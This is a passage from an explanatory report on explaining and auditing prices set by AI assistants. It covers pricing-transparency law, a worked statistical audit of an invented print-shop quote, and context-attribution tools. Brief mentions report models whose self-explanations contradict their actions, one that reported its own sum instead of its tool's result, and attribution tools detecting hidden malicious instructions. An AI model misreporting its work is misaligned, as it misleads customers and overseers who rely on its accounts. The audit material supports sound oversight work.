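The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued to block the New York law, arguing that the required sentence violated retailers' freedom of speech. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025, as Stempel reported for Reuters. He found the sentence accurate and not misleading, according to Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Survives First Amendment Challenge*. The dismissal ended a pause on enforcement, so businesses had to start complying, as the law firm Loeb explains in *Now Enforceable in New York*. The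 retailers appealed, and the New York Attorney General filed the state's *Brief for Appellee* in February 2026. A business in New York should check whether the appeals court has since ruled.

Similarly, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires an online seller to tell consumers when it has used automated decision-making to personalize a price.

A business can meet this kind of duty without understanding its model, but it may not know when the duty applies. The print shop's log shows that the assistant received the customer's emails, but doesn't show whether they affected the price. A cautious owner could display the notice whenever the model has personal data, or keep the emails out of the step that sets the price. The notice doesn't tell the customer which data affected the price or whether the data raised it.

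### The right to an explanation in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has stricter rules for fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

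The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman identified as CK a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The company relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, which rated CK as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. But the score it sent her showed very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

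An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the second court said that Dun & Bradstreet should give CK the following:

- the personal data it had used
- its mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

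The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check this information.

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form that was concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The complexity of a system does not excuse a business from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

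Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that the details were a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this argument must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same applies when an explanation would reveal other people's personal data. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow this general exclusion.

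### What a deployer of a closed model could show

The words "actually applied" create a problem for anyone using a language model. In its prompt, the print shop told the assistant to add 30% to cost, but the assistant added about 17.7%. If the law required an explanation of that quote, sending the customer the prompt would repeat Dun & Bradstreet's mistake of describing a method that doesn't match the result.

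The model's own account of its decision is weak evidence too. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports 11 cases in negotiations between AI agents where a model accepted a deal that it recommended rejecting in its written explanation.

The CJEU's suggestion about varying the data is more practical, because a deployer can do it without seeing the model's weights. Suppose a phone company uses a rented model to approve contracts, and the model refuses an applicant with two late payments. The company runs the application 100 times unchanged and 100 times without the late payments. If the model refuses 90 times with the late payments and 20 times without them, the company can truthfully say that they made a refusal much more likely.

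It is less clear whether this would satisfy a court. The judgment does not discuss systems that give different answers to the same data. The company also has to choose which details to vary, so it could miss the one that mattered most. Still, the test results would be much better evidence than an explanation written by the model, especially if the company ran the test soon after the decision, while the same model version was still available.

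The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may apply even when a person signs off on the decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU held in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A court might apply similar reasoning to an employee who approves whatever a language model recommends.

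An ordinary quote for flyers would probably not have a significant enough effect to trigger these rules. But CK's contract cost only €10 a month, so a small sum doesn't guarantee that a decision is exempt.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the specific reasons a lender refused them credit. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), an article by the law firm Debevoise, gives the example of a mortgage applicant with a low credit score, high debts relative to income, and inadequate collateral. The lender has to identify the main reasons, but it doesn't have to list everything it considered or describe how the factors combined.

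This duty is in the statute, so only Congress can repeal it. But regulators can change the detailed rules, and a lender should check the current version before designing its notices.

Debevoise argues in an article that businesses can already explain most generative AI decisions about as well as human ones, since a loan officer doesn't know the exact weight of every factor either. The comparison is fair, but the article's example of an AI tool for reviewing résumés assumes that the tool can name the two factors that mattered most. Debevoise also warns that a language model's explanation of its own output almost certainly won't be accurate. A lender that copied that explanation into a refusal letter could therefore give the applicant the wrong reasons.

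The lender could test the reasons by changing one factor at a time, as in the phone company example. It could also make the decision with fixed rules and use the language model only to write the letter.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act imposes its own duties to explain and keep records, mostly for uses it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these uses, only a few of which involve prices.

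| Use of AI | In the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Pricing life or health insurance for an individual | Yes |
| Assessing an individual's creditworthiness | Yes, except to detect fraud |
| Pricing car or home insurance | No |
| Pricing flyers, flights or groceries | No |

Three articles matter most to a deployer of a high-risk system. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that describe its abilities and limits. Under the Act, the provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The provider may be a software vendor rather than the company that trained the underlying model. An insurer that builds its own pricing tool on another company's model could be both provider and deployer.

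Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide the explanation, according to the unofficial guide *EU AI Act Article 86*. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 can also apply when a human makes the final decision using the system's output.

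The EU has postponed many of these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved the start of the main rules for Annex III systems, including Articles 13 and 26, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. If a system is already on the market by then, the rules will generally apply only after a significant change to its design. A health insurer could therefore use an older pricing system for years without meeting these rules.

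The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The amendments did not postpone that article, and the Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is uncertain whether anyone can use the right before then. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to finalize them.

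### Questions to ask a provider

A deployer can keep its own logs, but it depends on others for information about the model and might need to ask them many questions. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's technical requirements into 488 questions about systems that screen job applicants.

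The questions are for companies that build such systems, but a business that deploys one could ask its vendor many of them. The table adapts five to pricing and adds examples of useful answers.

| Question | Useful answer |
|---|---|
| Does the log store full inputs and outputs, or only details such as the time? | The full text, including fetched documents |
| Does the log identify the version of any outside model? | A dated model name for every call |
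| How do you detect changes to the log or deletions from it? | An alert, and a separate copy that the system can't edit |
| Does the explanation shown to users reflect how the system produced its output, and how did you check? | Results of tests that changed the stated factors |
| What happens if the outside model changes or stops working? | Advance notice, a set of test cases to rerun, and a backup |

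A vendor that can't answer the fourth question may be offering only a plausible summary.

Punzi and colleagues also give examples of evidence a company can collect when it builds on someone else's model. With a closed model, this includes prompt templates, logs, and reports of ablation tests, which remove one detail and measure the effect. With an open model, the company can add evidence from inside the model, such as feature attribution. The researchers have not yet tested their questions with users in a working recruitment system.

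Even a cooperative vendor may lack information about the model its product is built on. The AI Act requires the company that trained a general-purpose model to give fairly general documentation to businesses that build on it. Regulators can demand much more, including details of the training process and the reasons for important design choices. Punzi and colleagues argue that this leaves vendors legally responsible for systems they can't fully examine, and leaves deployers with even less information.

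Article 25(4) of the Act is meant to reduce this gap by requiring written agreements about the information and technical access that high-risk systems need. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this requirement. The EU's AI Office may publish model terms for these agreements, but had not done so when Punzi and colleagues wrote their paper. A small business is unlikely to negotiate special terms with a large AI company, so it may do better to choose a vendor that already offers good answers.

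### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided who was responsible for a chatbot's mistake. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the website said the airline did not give these reductions after travel, and Air Canada refused his claim.

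The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known to trust one part of the website over another. It ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

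The tribunal held Air Canada liable because the chatbot's answer was misleading, the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and Moffatt had relied on it. It did not need to find out why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. By this reasoning, a deployer can't avoid responsibility by showing that nobody can trace its model's decisions. However, the ruling does not bind other courts, and a case with different facts could be decided differently.

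If a customer accepted the $412 quote, the print shop might have to honor it, depending on local contract law and whether the customer should have realized that the price was a mistake. The shop would find that hard to argue for a $43 discount, but it would be much easier to argue for the $1 Cybertruck. The most useful evidence would be an exact record of what the assistant and the customer wrote. Evidence that the shop tested the assistant and checked its quotes could help show reasonable care.

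### Whether more explanation helps customers

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Southern California built an economic model of two competing companies, using insurance as their main example. Customers were sometimes worse off when the law required both companies to explain their AI's decisions in full, Davis reports in *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*. The companies could have more reason to improve their products when they gave less than full explanations. The researchers recommend letting companies choose how much to explain.

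This result is a reason to be careful about requiring full explanations in every market. It is a weaker argument against a right like CK's, which exists so that a person can challenge a particular decision, because a policy that improves products on average could still leave someone unable to correct a wrong refusal.

Xie's economic model looks at a different question, which is what a business has to prove before a customer will accept its price. In the model, one AI agent sets a price for the seller and another decides whether to buy. The seller promises to leave the buyer a share η of the product's value, and the buyer insists on at least a share σ. Each agent makes its own estimate of the value, *m*ˢ for the seller and *m*ᴮ for the buyer. They can trade only if:

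(1 − η) × *m*ˢ ≤ (1 − σ) × *m*ᴮ

Suppose both sides agree that the buyer should keep 20% of the value. The seller's agent estimates that a print job is worth $600 to the customer, so it offers it for $480. The buyer's agent estimates that the job is worth $500, so it will pay at most $400. They don't trade, although both applied the same rule correctly.

The seller and the buyer's agent disagree about the value, so proof that the seller followed its rule would not help. It would help if the buyer's agent suspected that the seller had secretly broken its promise. To resolve a disagreement about value, the seller would have to show the evidence behind its $600 estimate and convince the buyer's agent to raise its own. Similarly, a log that proves the print shop charged cost plus 30% can settle an argument about the markup, but it won't persuade a customer who thinks $455 is too much for flyers.

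In one of Xie's numerical examples, proof that the seller was keeping its promise led both sides to adopt less defensive policies and raised the seller's payoff by about 29%, before the cost of providing the proof. That figure comes from assumed values, not real transactions. In the model, sellers left to themselves may provide too little proof, because they pay for it while buyers get some of the benefit by doing fewer checks. But a seller may provide too much if the proof mainly helps it charge higher prices.

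## A worked audit of one price

The print shop's owner can investigate the $412 quote without access to the model's internals. The owner replays the saved context many times, then runs ablation tests, which remove one passage at a time, and can do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet. All of the shop's figures in this section are invented for illustration.

### Step 1: Save the context and the model version

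The owner first creates a file that nobody will edit and copies into it, in the original order, everything the assistant read: the prompt, the customer's request, the four emails and the cost tool's result of $350. The file should also record the model's dated name, the temperature, and any setting for how long the model reasons. If the log contains only an undated name, the owner should note the date and start the audit soon, before the provider switches that name to a newer version.

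Each replay has to start a new conversation, or the model could read its earlier answers. The cost tool should return the saved $350, because a live lookup might return a different cost. The software also must not email the customer the 20 new quotes. It is safest to rerun everything from the customer's request onwards, so that an edit doesn't also remove hidden reasoning.

The owner should decide in advance how many runs to do and how to count a reply with no price in it, such as a question about paper. Otherwise the owner may be tempted to stop as soon as the results look convincing. An owner who can't call the model directly can ask the vendor to run the saved file and send back the prices.

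### Step 2: Replay the quote 20 times

Suppose the replays give these prices, sorted from lowest to highest:

408, 415, 415, 415, 420, 420, 430, 437, 445, 445, 450, 455 (eight times), 460

The mean is $440. The standard deviation, which measures how far prices typically are from the mean, is $18. The $412 quote is $28 below the mean, or about 1.6 standard deviations (28 / 18). If the prices followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve, about 6% of them would be $412 or lower. The spreadsheet formula =NORM.DIST(412, 440, 18, TRUE) gives this figure.

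The 6% is a rough estimate because these prices don't follow a bell curve. Eight are exactly right, and six are bunched between $408 and $420. A direct count gives 5%, since one of the 20 replays came out at $412 or less, but with so few replays the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

The $43 gap therefore has two parts. Chance accounts for the $28 between the quote and the mean. The other $15, between the mean and the correct $455, is too large to be chance. If the owner repeated all 20 replays, the mean would typically vary by only about $4 (its standard error, 18 / √20), so something about this context lowers the average price.

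The owner chose this quote because it was low, so a 6% result is not suspicious in itself. A shop that sends 100 quotes like it should expect about six at $412 or below. The more worrying result is that 12 of the 20 replays broke the markup rule.

### Step 3: Remove one passage at a time

The owner suspects that the words "stay competitive" and the customer's emails affected the price. One of the emails mentions another shop's price of $415. The ablation tests use 20 runs of each version.

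| Context | Mean price (illustrative) | Rise from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $440 | |
| Without "stay competitive" | $454 | $14 |
| Without the emails | $451 | $11 |
| Without either | $455 | $15 |

Both means in each comparison vary by chance, so the owner needs the standard error of the difference between them. If every version has the same $18 standard deviation, it is:

18 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ $5.7

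If a passage had no effect, chance would produce a difference of more than about two standard errors ($11.20) only 5% of the time. The $14 effect of "stay competitive" is 2.5 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about 1.4% of the time, so the effect is fairly clear. The $11 effect of the emails is borderline, at 1.9 standard errors and a probability of about 5.3%.

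Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, recommend a permutation test, which doesn't require prices to follow a normal curve. The owner could do one with cards:

1. Write the 20 original prices and the 20 prices from the edited version on 40 cards.
2. Shuffle the cards and deal them into two piles of 20.
3. Note the difference between the piles' averages.
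4. Repeat many times, or have a computer do it.

*p* = (1 + shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one) / (1 + all shuffles)

If 13 of 999 shuffles produce a difference of $14 or more, *p* is 14 / 1,000, or 1.4%. The test needs no new runs of the model. Rauba and colleagues designed their version for written replies, so it compares how similar the replies are in meaning. For a quote, comparing the prices is enough.

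### How many runs are enough

The emails' borderline result could mean that they have little effect or that 20 runs are too few to show it. The chance that a test detects a real effect is its power. With 20 runs per version, the power to detect an $11 effect is only about 50%. Researchers often aim for 80%, which requires this many runs of each version:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 18² / 11² ≈ 42

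The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size at 80%. Because the effect is squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many runs, or about 168 for $5.50. The owner should do 42 new runs of each version instead of adding 22 to the old ones, because adding runs only when a result is borderline makes a false alarm more likely.

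Testing many passages has the same drawback. If none of the five passages in the assistant's context mattered, five tests would still carry up to a 23% risk of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵). Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests corrects for this, but even the effect of "stay competitive", at 1.4%, would then narrowly miss the new threshold of 1%. The owner can test the passages most likely to matter first and repeat any finding with new runs. If the difference were still $14 over 42 runs of each version, it would be 3.6 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance.

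### Step 4: Divide the effect between the passages

The separate effects add up to $25, but removing both passages raises the price by only $15. With neither passage in the context, the mean price is $455. Adding only the phrase lowers it by $4, to $451, and adding only the emails lowers it by $1, to $454. Adding both lowers it by $15, so $10 of the drop appears only when both are present. Perhaps the phrase gives the assistant a reason to cut the price, and the rival's $415 gives it a price to beat. Removing either passage removes that $10, so adding the two ablation results counts it twice.

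*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives an extreme example in which two inputs have no effect separately and an effect of 1 together. Removing either input alone shows an effect of 1, so the two measured effects add up to 2.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a joint effect so that the shares add up correctly. It averages the effect of adding each passage over every possible order:

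| Order of adding | Drop from "stay competitive" | Drop from the emails |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase, then emails | $4 | $11 |
| Emails, then phrase | $14 | $1 |
| Average (Shapley share) | $9 | $6 |

The shares add up to $15. Each share is the passage's effect on its own plus half of the shared $10. The equal split is a convention, and the owner can't learn anything from it about how the model works.

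A Shapley share also doesn't predict what an edit will do. Deleting "stay competitive" raises the mean by $14, not $9, so an owner deciding what to delete should use the ablation results. The shares are more useful for dividing responsibility, for instance between the employee who wrote the prompt and the vendor whose software fetched the emails.

The shares are also uncertain. With 20 runs per version, each has a standard error of about $4, which is too large to establish which passage has the larger share. Even the shared $10 is only 1.2 of its own standard errors from zero. Confirming it with 80% power would take about 102 runs of each of the four versions.

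The number of versions doubles with every passage, so five passages need 32 versions, or 640 runs at 20 runs per version. Naudot and colleagues show that the shares are guaranteed to add up only if the auditor stores and reuses each version's result, as in the table above. Running the model again each time a version comes up can leave a remainder, because its outputs vary randomly. They also tested shortcuts on GPT-4.1 mini, through OpenAI's ordinary service for developers. The model named a likely disease from a list of symptoms, and they calculated each symptom's share. Removing one symptom at a time was much faster than the full calculation, but how closely the results matched varied considerably.

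*A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) did test every combination, but on a much simpler task. Two open models had to complete "3+2=" after 8,192 prompts, built from seven optional instructions and ten worked examples, half of them wrong. Adding up the parts' separate effects explained 72% of the variation in Mistral-7B's results and 76% in gpt-oss-20b's. Allowing for combinations of examples raised this to about 85% and 80%. Two wrong examples together often did less harm than the sum of their separate effects.

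The instructions had unpredictable effects. The instruction "Pretend you're a math expert" slightly helped Mistral-7B but made gpt-oss-20b far less likely to give the right answer. The instruction "To do addition, subtract the two numbers" slightly helped both models.

### Step 5: Change one fact and check the response

An ablation test showed that the emails may affect the price, but not which part of them does. To find out, the owner can run a counterfactual test, which changes one fact and leaves the rest of the context in place. Before each test, the owner should write down whether and how the price should change under the shop's policy.

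| Change to the original context | Response required by policy | Mean of 20 runs (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| A different customer name | None | $437 |
| A markup of 40% instead of 30% | A rise of $35 | $474 |
| 4,000 flyers, costing the shop $620 | A price of $806 | $803 |
| A rival's price of $475 instead of $415 | None | $453 |

The name made no clear difference, since $3 is well within the standard error of $5.7. A test this small could still miss a $10 effect. The 40% markup is a check on the test itself. If the price had not risen, the owner should have suspected that the software was loading a different prompt.

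The assistant was probably trying to beat the rival's price. That price should have made no difference, but raising it to $475 raised the mean quote by $13, or 2.3 standard errors. A loyalty discount would not explain the rise, because the emails still showed that the customer had ordered before. The quotes for the larger order fit the same pattern. They were almost exactly right, and a $415 offer is not useful for pricing a job that costs the shop $620.

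Editing a fact also changes the wording, so before relying on this result, the owner needs to compare it with what happens when only the wording changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead reworded a sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. Without the second test, the gender result would have looked like bias.

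Repeating each run doesn't solve this problem. In another of their experiments, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the ordinary variation between runs, but only 2 of those 14 were clearly larger than the effect of rewording. The rewording should also change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. On one question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the researchers reworded more of the text.

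The owner could reword a friendly line in one of the emails and run the quote 20 more times. If the mean stays near $440, the $13 effect of the rival's price becomes more convincing. If the mean rises to $452, wording alone could explain the effect. The deletions in step 3 need a similar check, such as removing a harmless phrase of the same length as "stay competitive".

The audit so far takes 180 runs, 80 for the original and the ablation tests and 100 for the edits and the rewording. At an assumed price of two cents per run, the total is $3.60.

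### Tools that automate the tests

Testing a long context sentence by sentence would take far more runs. Context attribution tools reduce the work by estimating how much each part of a context contributed to a reply.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes a random half of the context's sentences in each run and measures how likely the model would be to give the same reply. It then fits a simple formula that scores each sentence, assuming that most sentences don't matter. Every run provides information about all of the sentences, so 32 runs can be enough, as in one example with 98 sentences. The tool ranked malicious instructions hidden in documents as the most influential text in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the type of attack. Using 32 runs costs about 32 times as much as the original reply.

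Later tools are designed to need less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) removes passages one at a time but saves work by reusing earlier calculations, testing groups of passages first, and using a smaller model as a stand-in. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which learns to predict the effect of removing text by using the model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Once trained, AT2 can analyze a new reply without removing any text, and it is about as accurate as methods that test many removals.

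*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the effect of removing each token, with a mathematical guarantee on the error. The guarantee depends on the model responding smoothly enough as tokens fade out. For an error of at most ε, the number of runs grows in proportion to √log(1/ε) / ε. Halving the error slightly more than doubles the runs, but a longer context doesn't increase them. So far, the researchers have tried the method on a small open model with one billion weights.

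| Method | What it needs from the model | Extra runs for a new reply |
|---|---|---|
| Replays and ablation tests | Replies only | 20 or more per version |
| ContextCite | Probability of a given reply | About 32 |
| AT2 | Attention weights | None, after training |
| Liaw and colleagues | Gradients (responses to tiny internal changes) | Depends on the accuracy required |

A shop that rents its model usually gets only the replies, so it can use only the method in the first row. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative for closed models. The researchers train a separate program on many of a model's prompts and replies. The program then picks out the prompt sentences that seem to have influenced a reply, without running the original model again. The researchers describe this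 as observational, not causal. The program might pick out the $415 email because $415 looks related to $412, whether or not the email affected the price. Like an AI agent of the kind Karvonen and colleagues used, it can suggest what to test by ablation.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared four tools, ContextCite, AttriBoT, TokenShapley and TracLLM, on three open models. They measured how well each tool's scores predicted the ranking of different text removals by their actual effect, with 1 being a perfect match. ContextCite scored 0.77 to 0.97, AttriBoT 0.75 to 0.94, and TokenShapley, the weakest, 0.11 to 0.56. This measure favors ContextCite, which is designed to predict such effects. When they instead checked whether the top-ranked passages were what the model needed to answer correctly, TracLLM did best in seven of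 nine comparisons.

All four tools had trouble with information that a model had already learned in training. Trinh and colleagues trained the models on some of the material, then supplied passages of both familiar and new material. The best tool correctly distinguished familiar passages from new ones 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Removing a passage doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so a useful passage can get a score near zero.

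This matters less to an owner who only wants to know what moved the price, because a passage that makes no difference when removed did not move it. But it is a good reason not to delete every low-scoring passage. If the sample quotes already imply a 30% markup, removing the written rule would barely change the price of flyers, even though the assistant might need the rule for a job unlike any of the samples.

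Repeated information can mislead in the same way. If two emails mention the $415 price, removing either one leaves the other, so each looks harmless. The owner should remove them together.

### What the audit leaves uncertain

Like the published prompt experiments, these tests explain average prices better than they explain any single quote. Under the rough normal curve, "stay competitive" raises the chance of a quote of $412 or less from about 1% to about 6%, so roughly one in six such quotes would have occurred without the phrase. Yang and colleagues mention newer work that comes closer to explaining a single run by using the same random draws for both versions, but a business that rents its model usually can't control those draws.

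Deleting the phrase also corrects the average quote but doesn't make individual quotes reliable. If the standard deviation stays at $18, about a third of the quotes will still be more than $18 away from the new mean of $454.

Removing text can create a prompt that the assistant would never see in real use. If the owner deletes the emails but leaves the heading "Past emails from this customer", the model may respond to the empty section. A deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. Replacing a passage is often better than deleting it. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates Shapley values for pieces of price information in a prompt, and replaces the pieces it leaves out with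 average figures. The print shop could replace the customer's emails with ordinary ones that don't mention a price.

The results apply only to the model as it was when the owner tested it, so the owner should repeat the 20 replays every few months and after any change to the model or the prompt. If the mean moves by more than about $11, the old explanation may no longer hold.

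## Designs that keep a price traceable

The print shop's quotes would vary even without "stay competitive" in the prompt. The owner could instead give the model a smaller job and let software or a person set the price, which would leave much less to explain.

### The model reads the order and code sets the price

In the simplest arrangement, the assistant only turns the customer's message into a form with fields for the product, quantity, paper and deadline. The cost tool uses the form to look up the $350 cost, and ordinary code multiplies it by 1.30, which gives $455 every time. The customer's emails can't lower that price, because the form has no field for a rival's price.

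The software should also insert the price into the reply. If the model writes the reply itself, it could still give the price as $412, much as Claude Opus 4.6 reported its own sum instead of the one from its code tool.

The main remaining risk is a misread order. If the assistant enters 4,000 flyers instead of 2,000, the cost tool returns $620, and the code correctly calculates $806 for the wrong job. It may be impossible to explain why the model misread the number, but anyone can find the mistake by comparing the form with the message. The customer can also catch the mistake if the quote lists the details.

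At C.H. Robinson, an American logistics company, a language model reads customers' emailed requests for freight quotes and replies with prices from the company's separate Dynamic Pricing Engine, according to FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson leveraging AI tools to answer email requests for quotes*. In a press release, C.H. Robinson (2024) reported 2,600 such quotes a day, with a response time of 32 seconds. In a later presentation, C.H. Robinson (2026) reported the same response time and added that account teams set the pricing strategy. Neither document includes an error rate or the share of disputed quotes that staff could trace.

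Vague messages are harder because once the software's guess is in a form, it looks the same as something the customer wrote. The company's vice president for AI mentions shipping orders that contain only "I have a load for Tuesday", where the software works out what is missing and fills it in. The print shop could have the assistant copy the customer's words next to each field and leave the field blank if there are none. A blank field would trigger a question to the customer.

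Moving a calculation into code doesn't always produce more right answers. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) gave models 100 invented tax cases. The models either worked out the tax themselves or wrote a program for a separate engine to run. If the program failed or took more than ten seconds, the researchers counted the case as unanswered.

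| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Model calculates | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 | Program calculates | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | Model calculates | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Program calculates | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | Accept only if both methods agree | 46 | 6 | 48 |

With programs, o3 got more cases right and GPT-5 got fewer, but both gave fewer wrong answers. An employee can handle an unanswered request in a few minutes, which is usually better for a shop than sending out a wrong price. These models are from 2025, and they had to translate the tax law again for every case. The print shop's code would contain one rule that a person had already checked, so the model would have less to get wrong.

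### Rules that a person approves

A 30% markup is easy to put into code. "Stay competitive" isn't, because it doesn't specify how far to go. A model can help by proposing precise rules for the owner to approve or reject, such as these:

1. The price is cost × 1.30.
2. If the customer has a lower written offer for the same job, match it, but never go below cost × 1.20.

For the $350 job, the second rule sets a minimum of $420. The rival's $415 is below that, so the code quotes $420. If the owner rejects the second rule, the code quotes $455. In both cases the owner can point to the line that produced the price. The model's reasons for proposing a rule matter little, because the owner accepted it on its merits.

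Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, tested a system that keeps prices traceable in commercial contracts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates each pricing clause into a rule once. Another agent tests the rule on made-up cases, legal engineers compare it with the contract, and code then applies it to every transaction. A small model only chooses the rule that fits a request and supplies the facts. The researchers compared this system with larger models that read the whole contract each time. They ran the comparison on 400 simulated transactions under four real contracts.

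| System | Accuracy, all four contracts | Accuracy, transport contract |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.5% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.8% | 46% |
| Reviewed rules applied by code | 99.5% | 98% |

The transport contract was the hardest, with 76 branches and price brackets. The larger models almost never got the arithmetic wrong. In 71% of their errors, they used the wrong input, for example by applying one weight class's rate to a shipment in another. The rule-based system made two errors, both from the small model, which once chose the wrong clause and once left out some facts.

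The system records the inputs, the bracket that matched and every intermediate calculation. Each rule has a start and end date, so the business can recalculate an old price under the rule that applied at the time. That would have ruled out one possible explanation at the print shop, that the sample quotes came from a year when prices were lower.

Both researchers work for Delos AI, the company that built the system. They report that it has handled about 1,000 billing events a month for over a year, but give no error rate for that period. They also warn that if the model misinterprets a clause, the error repeats in every transaction until someone corrects it. If the print shop's code had 1.03 instead of 1.30, it would quote $360.50 for every $350 job. A repeated error like this is easier to find than an occasional one, but it can cost far more before anyone notices.

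Testing the rules on cases with known answers helps catch such errors. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn tax forms into programs, then corrected the programs against returns that people had prepared. The corrected programs got all 51 new returns right, while the best model working alone reached 66% accuracy. With only 51 returns tested, the programs' true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The print shop could run a similar check on old invoices that it knows are correct.

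*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes another safeguard, requiring the model to cite the passage behind each rule it writes. The paper argues that these citations are dependable because the model can identify which source it used. The hint experiments cast doubt on this, but the owner can check whether a rule follows from the cited passage without knowing whether the model used it.

### Price limits and discount codes

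Some owners want an assistant that can bargain. The software could let it choose a price within a range if it also selects a discount code. For example, the print shop could set a floor of cost plus 15%, or $402.50 for this job, and a ceiling of $455.

| Code | What the software checks | Lowest price for this job |
|---|---|---|
| NONE | Nothing | $455.00 |
| RETURNING | The customer has a paid order on file; discount of up to 5% | $432.25 |
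| RIVAL | A written offer is on file; match it but don't beat it | $415.00 |
| OTHER | An employee has approved the price | $402.50 |

The $412 quote is above the floor, so the limits alone would allow it. But it is too low for either RETURNING or RIVAL, so the software would hold it until an employee approved it. The limits would still cap the shop's loss on this job at $52.50.

The assistant may use a discount code to justify a price it chose for another reason. If it offers $435 under RETURNING, the software can confirm that the customer has ordered before, but not that this is why the assistant lowered the price. The rival's $415 price may have influenced it instead. The shop can reduce this problem by attaching a fixed discount to each code, so that RETURNING always gives $432.25. The code then determines the price, and the owner only needs to investigate why the assistant chose that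 code, using the same ablation tests as before.

The software has to enforce price limits. In Project Vend, a compulsory price check in the prompt made quotes more realistic, but the model might not follow a minimum price that is only written in the prompt.

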